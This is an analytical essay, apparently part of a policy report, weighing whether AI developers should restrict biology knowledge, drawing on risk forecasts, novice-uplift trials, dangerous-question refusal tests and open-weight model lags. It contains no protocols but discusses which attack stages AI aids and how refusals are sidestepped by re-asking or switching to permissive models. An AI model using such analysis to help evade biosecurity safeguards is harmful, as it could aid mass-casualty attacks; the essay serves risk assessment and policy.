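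That conversion is rough, and it attributes the whole increase to the capability. A conditional forecast is what a person would believe after learning that AI had passed the test, and an early pass would also suggest fast progress in general. Participants could therefore raise their estimates because they expected other abilities to arrive too, even if they thought troubleshooting skill alone added little risk.

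Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists' test score until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so when the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio checked in April 2025. These forecasts were wrong by at least five years, and a test score is far easier to predict than a terrorist attack.

Taken literally, the survey then implied that the risk was already 1.5%. But a later panel's median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, although the definition now also included outbreaks that did at least $1 trillion of damage. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed this panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3's result was known. The two panels were different, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that people predict large increases in risk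 when they imagine a capability and much smaller ones once it exists, perhaps because they find that a high test score changes less than they had expected.

Members of the second panel disagreed widely around their median of 0.3%. A quarter put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, 200 times as high. The median would be the same whether the most worried quarter said 1% or 50%. In the 2025 survey, estimates of how likely a novice was to succeed in the laboratory also varied by several orders of magnitude. Answers about whether any known virus design could cause an epidemic fell into two clusters, one high and one low, so Righetti gave that question little weight in his model.

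Parry and colleagues then told the panel that, in a laboratory trial, AI models from mid-2025 had given novices no significant help. Most members had expected the models to help a good deal. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the fifteen who had predicted the trial's result most accurately, the estimate fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Panel members had also said they would put the risk at 0.7% if a later trial found that a quarter of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, and at 1.3% if half succeeded with AI.

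The first group of forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well on a virology test, and the second overestimated how much it would help people with laboratory work. Correcting these errors would move H in opposite directions. The fall to 0.2% is also evidence about the models of mid-2025, whereas companies imposed their broadest restrictions a year later, on much stronger models.

### What the estimates leave out

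Righetti suggests reading his result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI, because it covers few kinds of attacker. It omits states and larger organisations, such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that failed to make biological weapons and turned to sarin gas. He left them out partly because several earlier assessments suggest that skilled groups may already be able to carry out such an attack, in which case AI would add less to their chances. But a group with better facilities might benefit more from the same advice. No one has published an estimate of either effect, so a company mainly concerned about a state laboratory has no public estimate of H to use.

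The main scenario is also limited to known viruses. In a separate scenario, AI also helps to find a new virus, and the expected toll rises to 52,000 deaths a year (4,000 to 985,000). The chance of an epidemic rises only slightly, from 1.05% to 1.3%. Most of the increase in deaths comes from Righetti's assumption that the virus would be deadlier, with the average epidemic killing 10 million people instead of 2.5 million. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's threshold for novel weapons, so the larger figure is a poor basis for restricting that model or a weaker one.

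Leaving out attacks with agents that do not spread between people probably matters less. Righetti cites a count of nine deaths from bioterrorism worldwide between 1970 and 2019. He calculates that reaching even 1,000 expected deaths a year would take more than ten attacks a year that each killed over 100 people. He makes an exception for anthrax produced on an industrial scale, which he thinks a lone attacker could not make.

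The forecasting surveys cover more causes but provide less detail. Their "human-caused" category includes laboratory accidents, which a chatbot's refusals would do little to prevent, and the published forecasts do not separate accidents from attacks. They also give only the chance that deaths pass 100,000, so estimating H requires an average death toll from another source.

### Agreement without a track record

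The baselines agree to within a factor of three (Righetti's 0.15%, his reviewers' 0.1% and the survey's 0.3%), although they describe somewhat different events. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a cost-benefit study, treats forecasts from an earlier tournament run by the same institute as "the gold standard" for estimating biological catastrophes. It argues that they are probably the best available, since many people with good records made them after debating with experts. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate.

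The agreement would count for more if the forecasters had worked independently. Righetti helped write the 2025 survey and used its answers in his model. His reviewers saw his estimates before giving their own, which he acknowledges may have anchored them, and he chose the five superforecasters on the institute's recommendation because they had done well in that survey. However, he says he did not know the survey's overall figure when he made his own estimate. In the later panel, the range of forecasts narrowed after members saw the trial result and each other's answers. Parry and colleagues describe this as greater consensus, but comparing answers can bring forecasts closer together without making them more accurate.

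Since September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute has also published weekly forecasts of biological and other catastrophes made by a group of AI models, as described in its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The models search the web before they answer. If they find existing estimates and repeat them, their agreement with those estimates is not new evidence.

Bridget Williams, who also led the 2025 survey, reports that most participants in the earlier tournament, held in 2022, counted only actual attacks as past cases. This gave them a historical rate of zero for most questions about biological weapons, so they had to rely on judgement for any higher estimate. The median estimate of the chance that a pathogen would wipe out humanity by 2100 was 1.01% among seven biological risk experts, more than 80 times the median of 0.012% among 77 superforecasters. Williams found it unclear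 which group to trust. The superforecasters had proved themselves mainly on short-term questions, and the institute had recruited some of the experts through organisations that work on existential risk, so they were probably more worried than their colleagues.

Forecasters usually improve by comparing their predictions with what happens, but they can seldom do this for very rare events. If the yearly chance of a lone-attacker epidemic is 0.15%, the chance of going 50 years without one is 93%. If the yearly chance is ten times lower, that rises to 99%. Fifty years without such an epidemic would therefore provide almost no evidence about which figure is right. Even at 1% a year, the level in Righetti's AI scenario, the chance of going 50 years without one is about 60%, so if AI raised the risk sevenfold, there would still probably be no such epidemic in that time.

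## Estimating how much AI help adds to an attacker's chances

Righetti's estimate of the deaths AI could add each year assumes a hypothetical trial in which AI help raises the share of STEM graduates who can produce a virus by ten percentage points. In summer 2025 he helped run a real trial on much the same question, and people with AI did no better overall than people without it. Yet models of the same generation outscored most virologists on written tests. Anyone estimating how much AI helps an attacker has to explain the difference between the trial and test results, and judge how far each applies to the stronger models of 2026.

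A company deciding what to withhold also needs to know s, the share of the uplift that depends on the withheld knowledge. Researchers have rarely studied s directly, but several results are relevant.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

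Participants spent eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory, working alone on five tasks. They had to measure small volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive in culture, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus of the type used in gene therapy, and measure RNA. Together the tasks model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how. The team had registered in advance the main outcome it would measure, and the people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

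That main outcome was completion of the three central tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to estimate the effect of AI with any precision. The team had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates it saw, a true doubling of the odds would have produced a statistically significant result only about a third of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. The upper end would mean an increase from 6.6% to about 17%, so the trial does not rule out the ten-point increase that Righetti assumed, although his scenario concerned a more complex virus.

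AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%). The AI group succeeded at this task about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of them a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed the step.

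After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that people were 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task with AI, but the range of uncertainty, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes the possibility that AI had no effect.

The participants' conversations with the models suggest why the help was uneven. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but in the DNA task they often recommended the wrong sequences and reagents. People with AI first requested materials sooner than people without it, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was less useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

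### Tests at a computer

Each question in the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test from the 2025 survey of forecasters, lists several statements, and the test-taker must select all the correct ones. Experts average about 22% on questions in their own field when they can use the internet but not AI. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of these experts, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), a post by a member of the laboratory trial's team. By September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 had scored 58%.

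Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* rates this test as much more informative about real risk than its rivals, partly because it targets tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by doing and seldom write down. However, the questions leave out explicitly hazardous material, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that the test does not measure "end-to-end biological misuse capability". The test also does not measure introductory biology. A high score is evidence about troubleshooting, which SecureBio would place mostly in its dual-use research set.

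Testing a model alone also doesn't show whether a beginner could use its knowledge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several AI models from the first half of 2025, and others had only the internet. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and a little over 17% with AI, or roughly three and a half times as high. The paper's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of right to wrong answers in each group. The table gives four of the results.

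| Task set | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| A coding task from ABC-Bench | 16.7% | 77.8% | no baseline |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | no baseline |

Novices with AI beat the experts on both troubleshooting tests in the table. About 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, so the safeguards seem to have hindered them very little.

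Long-Form Virology was the only set in which AI brought no gain. Every novice in that set received the published paper describing the method. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage, because participants only had to interpret the right source rather than find it. If so, AI helped mainly by locating specialist literature, and its explanations added little for someone who already had the paper. The evidence is weak, because an error left participants without part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

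When Zhang and colleagues asked participants what had been most useful about the AI, 35% chose explanations of concepts and only 12% chose the detection of errors. But in an analysis of the written answers, AI access raised the frequency of major corrections by 37 percentage points, and the researchers concluded that error correction probably accounted for more of the improvement than explanations did. The 37-point estimate has a wide range of uncertainty (6 to 67 points), and an AI model did the classifying. Still, it suggests that participants overrated the textbook-like explanations and underrated the help with correcting errors.

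### Why the two kinds of result diverge

Specialists write the questions in these tests in technical language, but a novice at a laboratory bench has to work out what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. Even at a computer, people with AI often scored lower than the models alone. On a molecular biology test in Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI averaged 25%, while models working alone reached 49%. A novice in a laboratory can use even less of the model's ability, because the model has only what the person thinks to describe or photograph. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture.

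The cell culture results only partly support the usual explanation for the rest of the gap, which is tacit skill. Keeping a culture free of contamination and judging by eye whether cells are healthy are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text, which would explain the popularity of YouTube. But the researchers had expected the task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, and more than half of the internet group mastered it without one. Anthropic had seen something similar in a 2024 pilot of basic laboratory tasks, where all eight participants did surprisingly well and AI made no visible difference. In the later trial, most participants failed at assembling DNA and producing the virus, where a single wrong choice of material could waste days of careful work.

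The trial also left out some of the problems an attacker would face. Participants had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, whereas an attacker would have to obtain both, perhaps without attracting attention. Participants also did the tasks separately and never had to combine them into one project. An attacker's chances would therefore be lower than the trial's success rates, with or without AI.

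The trial may, however, understate how much AI would help a persistent attacker, who might keep trying for a year or more and learn to use the models better than someone with four hours of training. The AI group's progress through the early steps would also matter more if people had longer to finish. But practice with a chatbot may not be enough by itself, since Hong and colleagues found that people who used AI more heavily did no better at cell culture. In its post, METR acknowledges that trials of this kind may underestimate what AI can do in practice, while maintaining that the risk in 2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from written tests. That seems right for the models of the time.

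### The models of 2026

No comparable laboratory trial of the 2026 models seems to be public. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's system cards, and almost all of it concerns written plans. Anthropic reported in April that it had asked biologists with doctorates to write a protocol for recovering a known virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 mistakes, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Protocols written with Claude Mythos Preview contained 4.3 mistakes on average, compared with 6.6 for the earlier Opus 4.6. The best protocol still contained two. Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0, so the biologists added little.

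By June the signs were stronger. Anthropic had six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI, plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams with a general microbiologist outperformed all three teams with a specialist in plant disease. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the teams finished in 16 hours. In September, Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams. The specialists did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists'.

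The exercise suggests that AI can substitute for *specialist* knowledge, at least on paper, when the user already has a doctorate in biology. It did not test whether AI could make up for the lack of a biology education, since every participant had one. Nor does it measure how much the model adds beyond the internet, because every team had the model.

The results for harmful work were more mixed. In June, five three-person teams, each including a biologist with a doctorate, used Mythos 5 to plan a hypothetical attack. They reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the job, but the model helped least with acquiring and producing the agent, and every plan had critical gaps. In September, Anthropic added that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. This fits the laboratory trial, in which novices acted on bad advice about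 materials.

Anthropic said in August that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift". It had been more guarded in June, when it called it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the underlying model could significantly help people with basic technical training. It was more confident that the model would materially improve well-resourced expert teams' chances of developing a novel weapon. The trials fit the judgement about expert teams better, because they show large time savings for people who can recognise a mistake, but none of them estimates the probability that anyone would succeed.

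The word "significant" is also a poor guide to the size of the effect. Until the spring, Anthropic defined its threshold for novel weapons as the ability to "significantly help" certain attackers. In April it conceded that many existing models already met this definition, read literally, and by June it had adopted a stricter one that requires a model to replace scarce human expertise. So a model can help significantly, in the ordinary sense, without meeting the company's threshold.

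### Whether knowledge is the bottleneck

Sceptics doubt that help with planning changes an attacker's chances much. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, point out that an attacker needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill as well as information, and that information helps mainly at an early stage. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. If the physical work stops nearly everyone else, better information would not be enough for them to succeed.

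The evidence at the time supported Peppin and colleagues. In 2023, small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack, and the organisers concluded that such models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible. But they had not compared the chatbots with an ordinary internet search. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, made that comparison in 2024 with 45 participants and found that AI did not significantly improve the plans. OpenAI also found no significant effect in a study of 100 people that compared access to GPT-4 with the internet alone. Peppin and colleagues noted that several of these studies were small and that one contractor was involved in most of them, so they asked for better research and did not claim to have proved AI harmless.

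Anthropic answered in 2025 that a chatbot, unlike a library, can respond when a person gets stuck. Websites contradict one another and can't be shown a failed experiment. In the company's own planning trials, people with Claude 4 models produced plans with substantially fewer critical failures than people with only the internet. This suggests that the null results of 2024 no longer held for planning.

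OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes work with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio in which GPT-5 improved a standard method for copying DNA over several rounds of experiments and introduced a novel mechanism. The work involved assembling DNA, the task on which models had misled the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial. The difference may be due to the model, the people working with it, or both.

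Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, instead dispute the sceptics' premise, arguing that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Their example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built an explosive. The case shows that a determined person can do difficult laboratory work, but it involved chemistry rather than biology, and one success is little evidence of how many others tried and failed.

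This dispute matters a great deal for restrictions on detailed help, but much less for restrictions on general biology. If Peppin and colleagues are right, withholding any kind of knowledge prevents few attacks. If Brent and McKelvey are right, clear and complete instructions could replace a teacher, so a company should guard them closely. If the danger comes from coaching, as Anthropic's reply implies, the company should restrict sustained help with a dangerous project. None of the three positions gives a reason to withhold an explanation of how a virus copies itself.

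### How much of the help is general knowledge

None of these trials varied access to general biology alone, and no other published trial seems to have done so. The comparison groups in the controlled trials had the internet, including its textbooks and lecture notes, so the measured uplift is what AI adds for somebody who can already look up the basics. The evidence on s will remain indirect until researchers compare a full model with one that answers everything except, say, introductory biology.

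Most of the evidence suggests that s is small for textbook facts. Anthropic asks outside experts to rate a model's uplift from 0 to 4. A model that offers nothing beyond "textbooks/simple web search" scores 0, so by the company's own measure it would give an attacker no uplift. Mythos Preview received a median rating of 2 in April, and Mythos 5.1 received the same median from biology experts in September. A 2 means that the model provides specific information that saves an expert time. Hong and colleagues' data also suggest that s is small. In the internet group, a test of nonverbal reasoning predicted who would succeed at cell culture. Earlier experience of biology did not, though hardly anybody in the trial had much of it.

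Routine laboratory technique is harder to dismiss. AI's clearest benefit at the bench was in cell culture, which universities teach and countless laboratories use every day, so it counts as general life-science knowledge. Suppose that the overall chance of completing a project is the product of the chances at each stage. Taking away AI help with cell culture alone would lower the chance at that stage from 68.8% to 55.3%, which cuts the overall chance by about a fifth. If all the AI's help together multiplies the overall chance by *m*, then AI accounts for a share (*m* − 1) / *m* of the successes, and the part of its help that rests on cell culture is:

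s ≈ 0.2 ÷ ((m − 1) / m)

Hong and colleagues' pooled model gives an *m* of 1.32 for the three central tasks, so *s* is about 0.8. Righetti assumed that AI helps far more, raising the share of STEM graduates who could produce a virus from 1% to 11%. That makes *m* 11 and *s* about 0.2.

These figures are very rough. The difference in cell culture may be partly due to chance, and some of the help was probably coaching, which a block on general explanations might not remove. But the calculation shows that routine technique can make up most of the uplift only when the total uplift is small, so a company cannot combine the large H from Righetti's scenario with the large s from the 2025 trial. Cell culture is also a poor choice for the one piece of knowledge to withhold, since more than half of the internet group learned it without AI.

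The share also depends on what the user already knows. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, specialists are likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, but not new foundational knowledge. The review suggests that people with some university biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask precise questions and evaluate the answers. Experts from a neighbouring field may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

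This last group provides the best argument for withholding some elementary material. A biochemist who moves into virology may ask a beginner's questions and have the skill to use the answers. But a trained scientist can also learn the basics of a new subject from a textbook. Advice on a particular experiment that keeps failing would be harder to replace.

For specialists and state laboratories, s is therefore probably close to zero for introductory biology. It may be larger for novices, but AI did not reliably help them finish the laboratory work. The models' progress since that trial has probably not strengthened the case for withholding the basics. The models of 2025 could already explain introductory biology well, and the gains reported in 2026 were in specialist planning and design, so any increase in H since then comes mostly from that kind of help.

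## Discounting for knowledge available elsewhere

The availability discount, a in the inequality, is the share of the withheld knowledge's contribution that attackers could get elsewhere. One can write it in terms of an attacker's chance of success:

a = (p_sub − p_0) / (p_full − p_0)

Here p_full is the chance with the unrestricted model, p_sub the chance with the best substitute, and p_0 the chance with neither. If these are 10%, 7% and 2%, the substitute supplies five of the eight percentage points the model would have added, and a is about 0.6. The discounts for several substitutes cannot be added together, because an attacker can use the best one.

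Textbooks and search engines count towards *a* only if *H* measures all the help a model gives, not just what the model adds to an internet search.

### Textbooks and search engines

A common objection to withholding biology knowledge is that all of it is already on the internet. For introductory material, this is almost entirely right. A textbook already selects the facts, puts them in order and explains them to beginners, which is most of what a chatbot does.

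Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, gave an early reply to the objection, arguing that a chatbot can combine many sources, adapt them to an untrained reader and raise points the reader did not know to ask about. Sandbrink's main example is the cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose lead scientist, Seiichi Endo, had a doctorate in virology. By one hypothesis, the cult's work on botulinum failed partly because Endo did not appreciate the difference between the bacterium and the toxin it produces. ChatGPT readily brought up this difference when Sandbrink tried it in June 2023.

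This case suggests that even basic knowledge can matter, because the missing fact was elementary. Endo could have found it in a microbiology textbook if he had known to look. So a textbook is not a perfect substitute for a tutor, and *a* is a little below 1 even for the basics. But a company could keep such a fact from someone like Endo only by withholding what introductory courses teach, and that person could still hear it from a colleague or another chatbot. Sandbrink also acknowledges that Aum had other reasons for failing.

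The reply is much stronger for high-risk detail. Endo's work on anthrax failed too, although he had access to relevant written protocols. Sandbrink suggests that a chatbot might have made the difference by tailoring the instructions and helping to find faults. He expects AI to affect some kinds of tacit knowledge more than others. Muscle memory, such as the feel of a pipette, would remain hard to get from a chatbot. But a chatbot might supply small adjustments that nobody has written down and insights that come from combining several fields, which a search engine usually can't. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, also give experts help that no library offers. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, experts can use them to test and refine far more designs than before.

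Textbooks and search engines are therefore a good substitute for a chatbot as a source of general knowledge, but a poor one for high-risk detail. Sandbrink's reply only distinguishes chatbots from written sources, though, so it is no reason to think that one company's chatbot is better than another's.

### Other companies' models

BioTIER, SecureBio's set of test questions, provides the broadest evidence about rival models. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers on the 398 questions that models should refuse to answer for the public, asking each model each question ten times. In one analysis they counted a question as answered unless the model refused at least seven times, which is reasonable, since an attacker can ask again. The most permissive model answered 379 questions (95.2%). Adding a second model raised the total to 384, and six models together answered 388.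 All 52 models refused the remaining ten.

An attacker gains almost nothing by collecting answers from many models, since one permissive model already answers nearly every question. The leading closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service, were more restrictive. Four of them together answered about 60% of the questions in July 2026, and Claude Opus 4.8 contributed nothing to that total.

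These results do not establish an a of 0.95, because the graders checked only whether an answer contained the substance of what the question asked for, not whether it was correct, complete or usable. They counted partial answers and answers with warnings. Marshall and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound on access to information, not a measure of how much an answer would help somebody.

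The distinction matters because errors accumulate over a long project. Suppose an attacker needs ten correct answers to have any chance of success. A model that is right 90% of the time gives all ten correctly in 35% of attempts, while a model that is right 70% of the time does so in only 3%. Both models answer every question, but the weaker one gives the attacker about a twelfth of the chance, so a is 0.08. A real attacker could check some answers and try again, so the example exaggerates the difference, but it shows how a permissive model could answer nearly every question and still replace little of the help a better model would give.

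The closed models' 60% may also be too low, because Marshall and colleagues asked each question directly, without trying to get past the safeguards as a determined attacker would.

Refusal policies also change quickly. Marshall and colleagues tested four closed models twice, a few weeks apart. One model's refusal rate on the dangerous questions rose by 28 percentage points, two models' rates fell by 12 and 15 points, and Opus 4.8's stayed the same. If an estimate of *a* depends on rivals' policies, it may be out of date within a month.

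These complications matter little for general knowledge. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless biology questions, and there is little reason to doubt that a good chatbot can explain the immune system correctly. If one company withholds the explanation, a student or an attacker can get it from another in a minute.

### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Users can run it without the developer's controls and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats this irreversibility as the reason checks before an open release matter so much. The irreversibility also sets a lower limit on *a*, because once an open-weight model can give a certain kind of help, no company can keep that help from attackers by refusing to provide it.

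The limit depends on how far these models trail the best closed ones. Researchers usually express this gap as a lag, the time since a closed model first did as well. The research institute Epoch AI collects its own estimates in *Open-weight models*. Two government bodies have made others: CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States, and UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute. CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. In July, its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered a newer Chinese model, which CAISI considered probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covered only cybersecurity.

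| Evaluator | Date in 2026 | Subject | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | General | The best since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | July | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

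The estimates differ partly because they rely on different tests. CAISI includes private tests, which developers cannot train for, and on one of these GLM-5.2 did much worse than its developer's own comparisons suggest. Epoch AI's four-month estimate also predates the public release of Fable 5 in June. The newsletter Interconnects, however, judged in July that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had cut the gap to perhaps three to five months. In cybersecurity, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the newest closed models. Most of this evidence fits a lag of four to eight months.

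Biology has no equally precise estimate. The closest comes from the non-profit SaferAI, which found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and cybersecurity tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. On CAISI's test of olympiad-level science problems, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%, compared with 79.5% for Opus 4.8 and 83.0% for Mythos Preview. That test also covers physics and chemistry. Each score has a standard error of about three points, so even the larger difference could be partly due to chance.

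Older evidence suggests that the gap between open and closed models in biology was already small in 2025. OpenAI compared its open-weight gpt-oss-120b with its best closed model on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting related to biological risk. *Threat Actor Profiling* reports that the open model scored only 1.2 percentage points lower and that two Chinese open-weight models did about as well. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that even after researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at tasks related to creating biological threats, it did worse than the closed o3.

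The gap may be wider for the specialist work that made the 2026 models worrying. SecureBio found that a pre-release OpenAI model beat every other model it had tested on the Virology Capabilities Test, so the best closed models are still improving at troubleshooting. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) predicts that data shortages will widen the divide between open and proprietary AI in biology. A company can pay for experiments and keep the results private, so developers of open models cannot learn them from published papers.

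The largest open-weight models also need expensive hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. But an attacker could rent the hardware, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware lagged the best models by a year or less.

Open-weight models could reliably answer general biology questions well before 2026, so their lag of a few months behind the leading closed models makes no difference to someone who wants to know how a virus enters a cell. For high-risk detail, that delay may be most of the benefit of a restriction.

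### When a weaker model answers

Anthropic's fallback model is also a substitute. Suppose that the best model solves 60% of hard troubleshooting problems and the fallback solves 40%. A researcher and an attacker whose identical questions go to the fallback each lose 20 percentage points of help. On an elementary question the two models might score 99% and 98%, so each person loses one point. Both sides of the inequality are then a twentieth as large, and the comparison between them has not changed. A fallback therefore reduces the harm from a bad restriction, but does not by itself justify the restriction.

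Some of the cost does not shrink, however. The user sees a notice, may rephrase the question and may wonder what was wrong with it. The average cost of a blocked request is therefore:

c = g × w + f

where g is the gap between the two models, w is what closing that gap would be worth to the user, and f is the fixed nuisance of being blocked. The protection is also proportional to g. As g approaches zero, the protection disappears but the nuisance remains, multiplied by every student who asks. For elementary biology, then, a fallback fails the test by a small amount per question over a very large number of questions.

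Opus 4.8, Fable's first fallback, refused about 95% of BioTIER's dangerous questions and answered most of the harmless ones, so it is wrong to treat the fallback as a model that answers everyone. It would usually have answered a student whose question the classifier flagged by mistake, and would usually have refused an attacker's dangerous question. On this account, the fallback keeps the protection and removes most of the harm from mistaken flags, which is the best argument for the design.

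But the attacker can also use another company's model. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kimi K3 was generally ahead of Opus 4.8 and behind Fable 5 on Moonshot's own benchmarks. Moonshot planned to release K3's parameters on 27 July 2026, seven weeks after Fable 5's launch. If K3 is as good at biology as at other subjects, an attacker refused by both of Anthropic's models loses only the difference in capability between Fable 5 and K3. That is no more than the student loses by getting an answer from Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5, so the two losses again shrink together.

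### What a delay is worth

A restriction on the best model can still buy time, even if everyone else catches up. Suppose that unrestricted AI help would raise expected deaths from zero to 12,000 a year, Righetti's central figure, over three years. Suppose also that restrictions keep attackers six months behind. Attackers then cause at each moment the harm they would otherwise have caused six months earlier. If the rise is steady, the rate at the end of the three years is 10,000 deaths a year instead of 12,000, which makes a about 0.83. If the risk then stops rising, attackers catch up half a year later and the restriction saves nobody after that. In total it has saved:

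12,000 deaths a year × 0.5 years = 6,000 deaths

The total is the same whether the risk rises steadily or in jumps. It holds only if the restriction covers all of the dangerous help and never fails, so a real restriction would save fewer. Even so, a few months can matter a great deal if H is near Righetti's estimate.

The delay could be worth more if people use it well. UK AISI treats the lag in cybersecurity as time to prepare, and the same reasoning applies to biology. Sandbrink, for example, recommends requiring suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders. If a six-month delay allowed such a rule to take effect before dangerous help became widespread, the benefit would outlast the delay. If nobody uses the time, the benefit is limited to the 6,000.

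This argument also implies that a restriction should expire. If open-weight models lag by four to eight months, they would match Fable 5 between October 2026 and February 2027, and Fable 5.2 between March and July 2027. Once they match a model, blocking that model's answers would protect almost nobody, though the company could still have reason to restrict a newer one.

Withholding general knowledge causes no delay, because textbooks contained it long before the models existed and open-weight models already explain it. For high-risk detail, the delay example gives an a of 0.83 and the earlier example of accumulating errors gives 0.08. Both values are illustrative, but the public evidence does not exclude either. The term (1 − a) could therefore be anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.92, a fivefold range. This uncertainty is large, but much smaller than the uncertainty in H.

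### Why each company can point to the others

A company's restriction achieves the full delay only if its closest rivals restrict the same help. If three companies offer equally capable models and an attacker needs only one, a company that refuses while the other two models answer prevents nothing, so its a is 1. Each company can truthfully make this argument about the other two. If all three act on it, none restricts the help, even though together they could have prevented all of the harm.

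Developers already reason partly in this way. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published with an open-weight model in November 2026, factored the "wide existing availability of comparable capability" into its judgement of chemical risk. OpenAI likewise compared gpt-oss with existing open and closed models when it studied the risks of releasing it. The comparison is fair for any single release, but each release adds to what is available, and the next developer can cite it. A series of small increases, each harmless by this standard, could add up to a large increase in risk.

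A company can avoid the trap by estimating *a* twice, once with its rivals as they are and once as if they all imposed the same restriction. Restricting general life-science knowledge fails both times because textbooks would still supply it if every AI company refused, so no agreement among those companies could make the restriction worthwhile. Restricting high-risk detail may fail the first time, if a permissive rival's model is nearly as good, but pass the second. The company then has a reason to restrict that detail even though its own refusal achieves little at first, provided it also works to get its rivals to do the same.

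Marshall and colleagues want developers to adopt a shared minimum standard, so that an attacker who is refused by one leading model gains nothing by trying another. Their results suggest that a developer can refuse more dangerous questions without refusing many more harmless ones. The closed model that refused 28 percentage points more of the dangerous questions on the second test still answered almost as many of the harmless ones. Marshall and colleagues also warn that a uniform standard could give every model the same blind spots. Most of the 52 models already answered every question on one dangerous topic.

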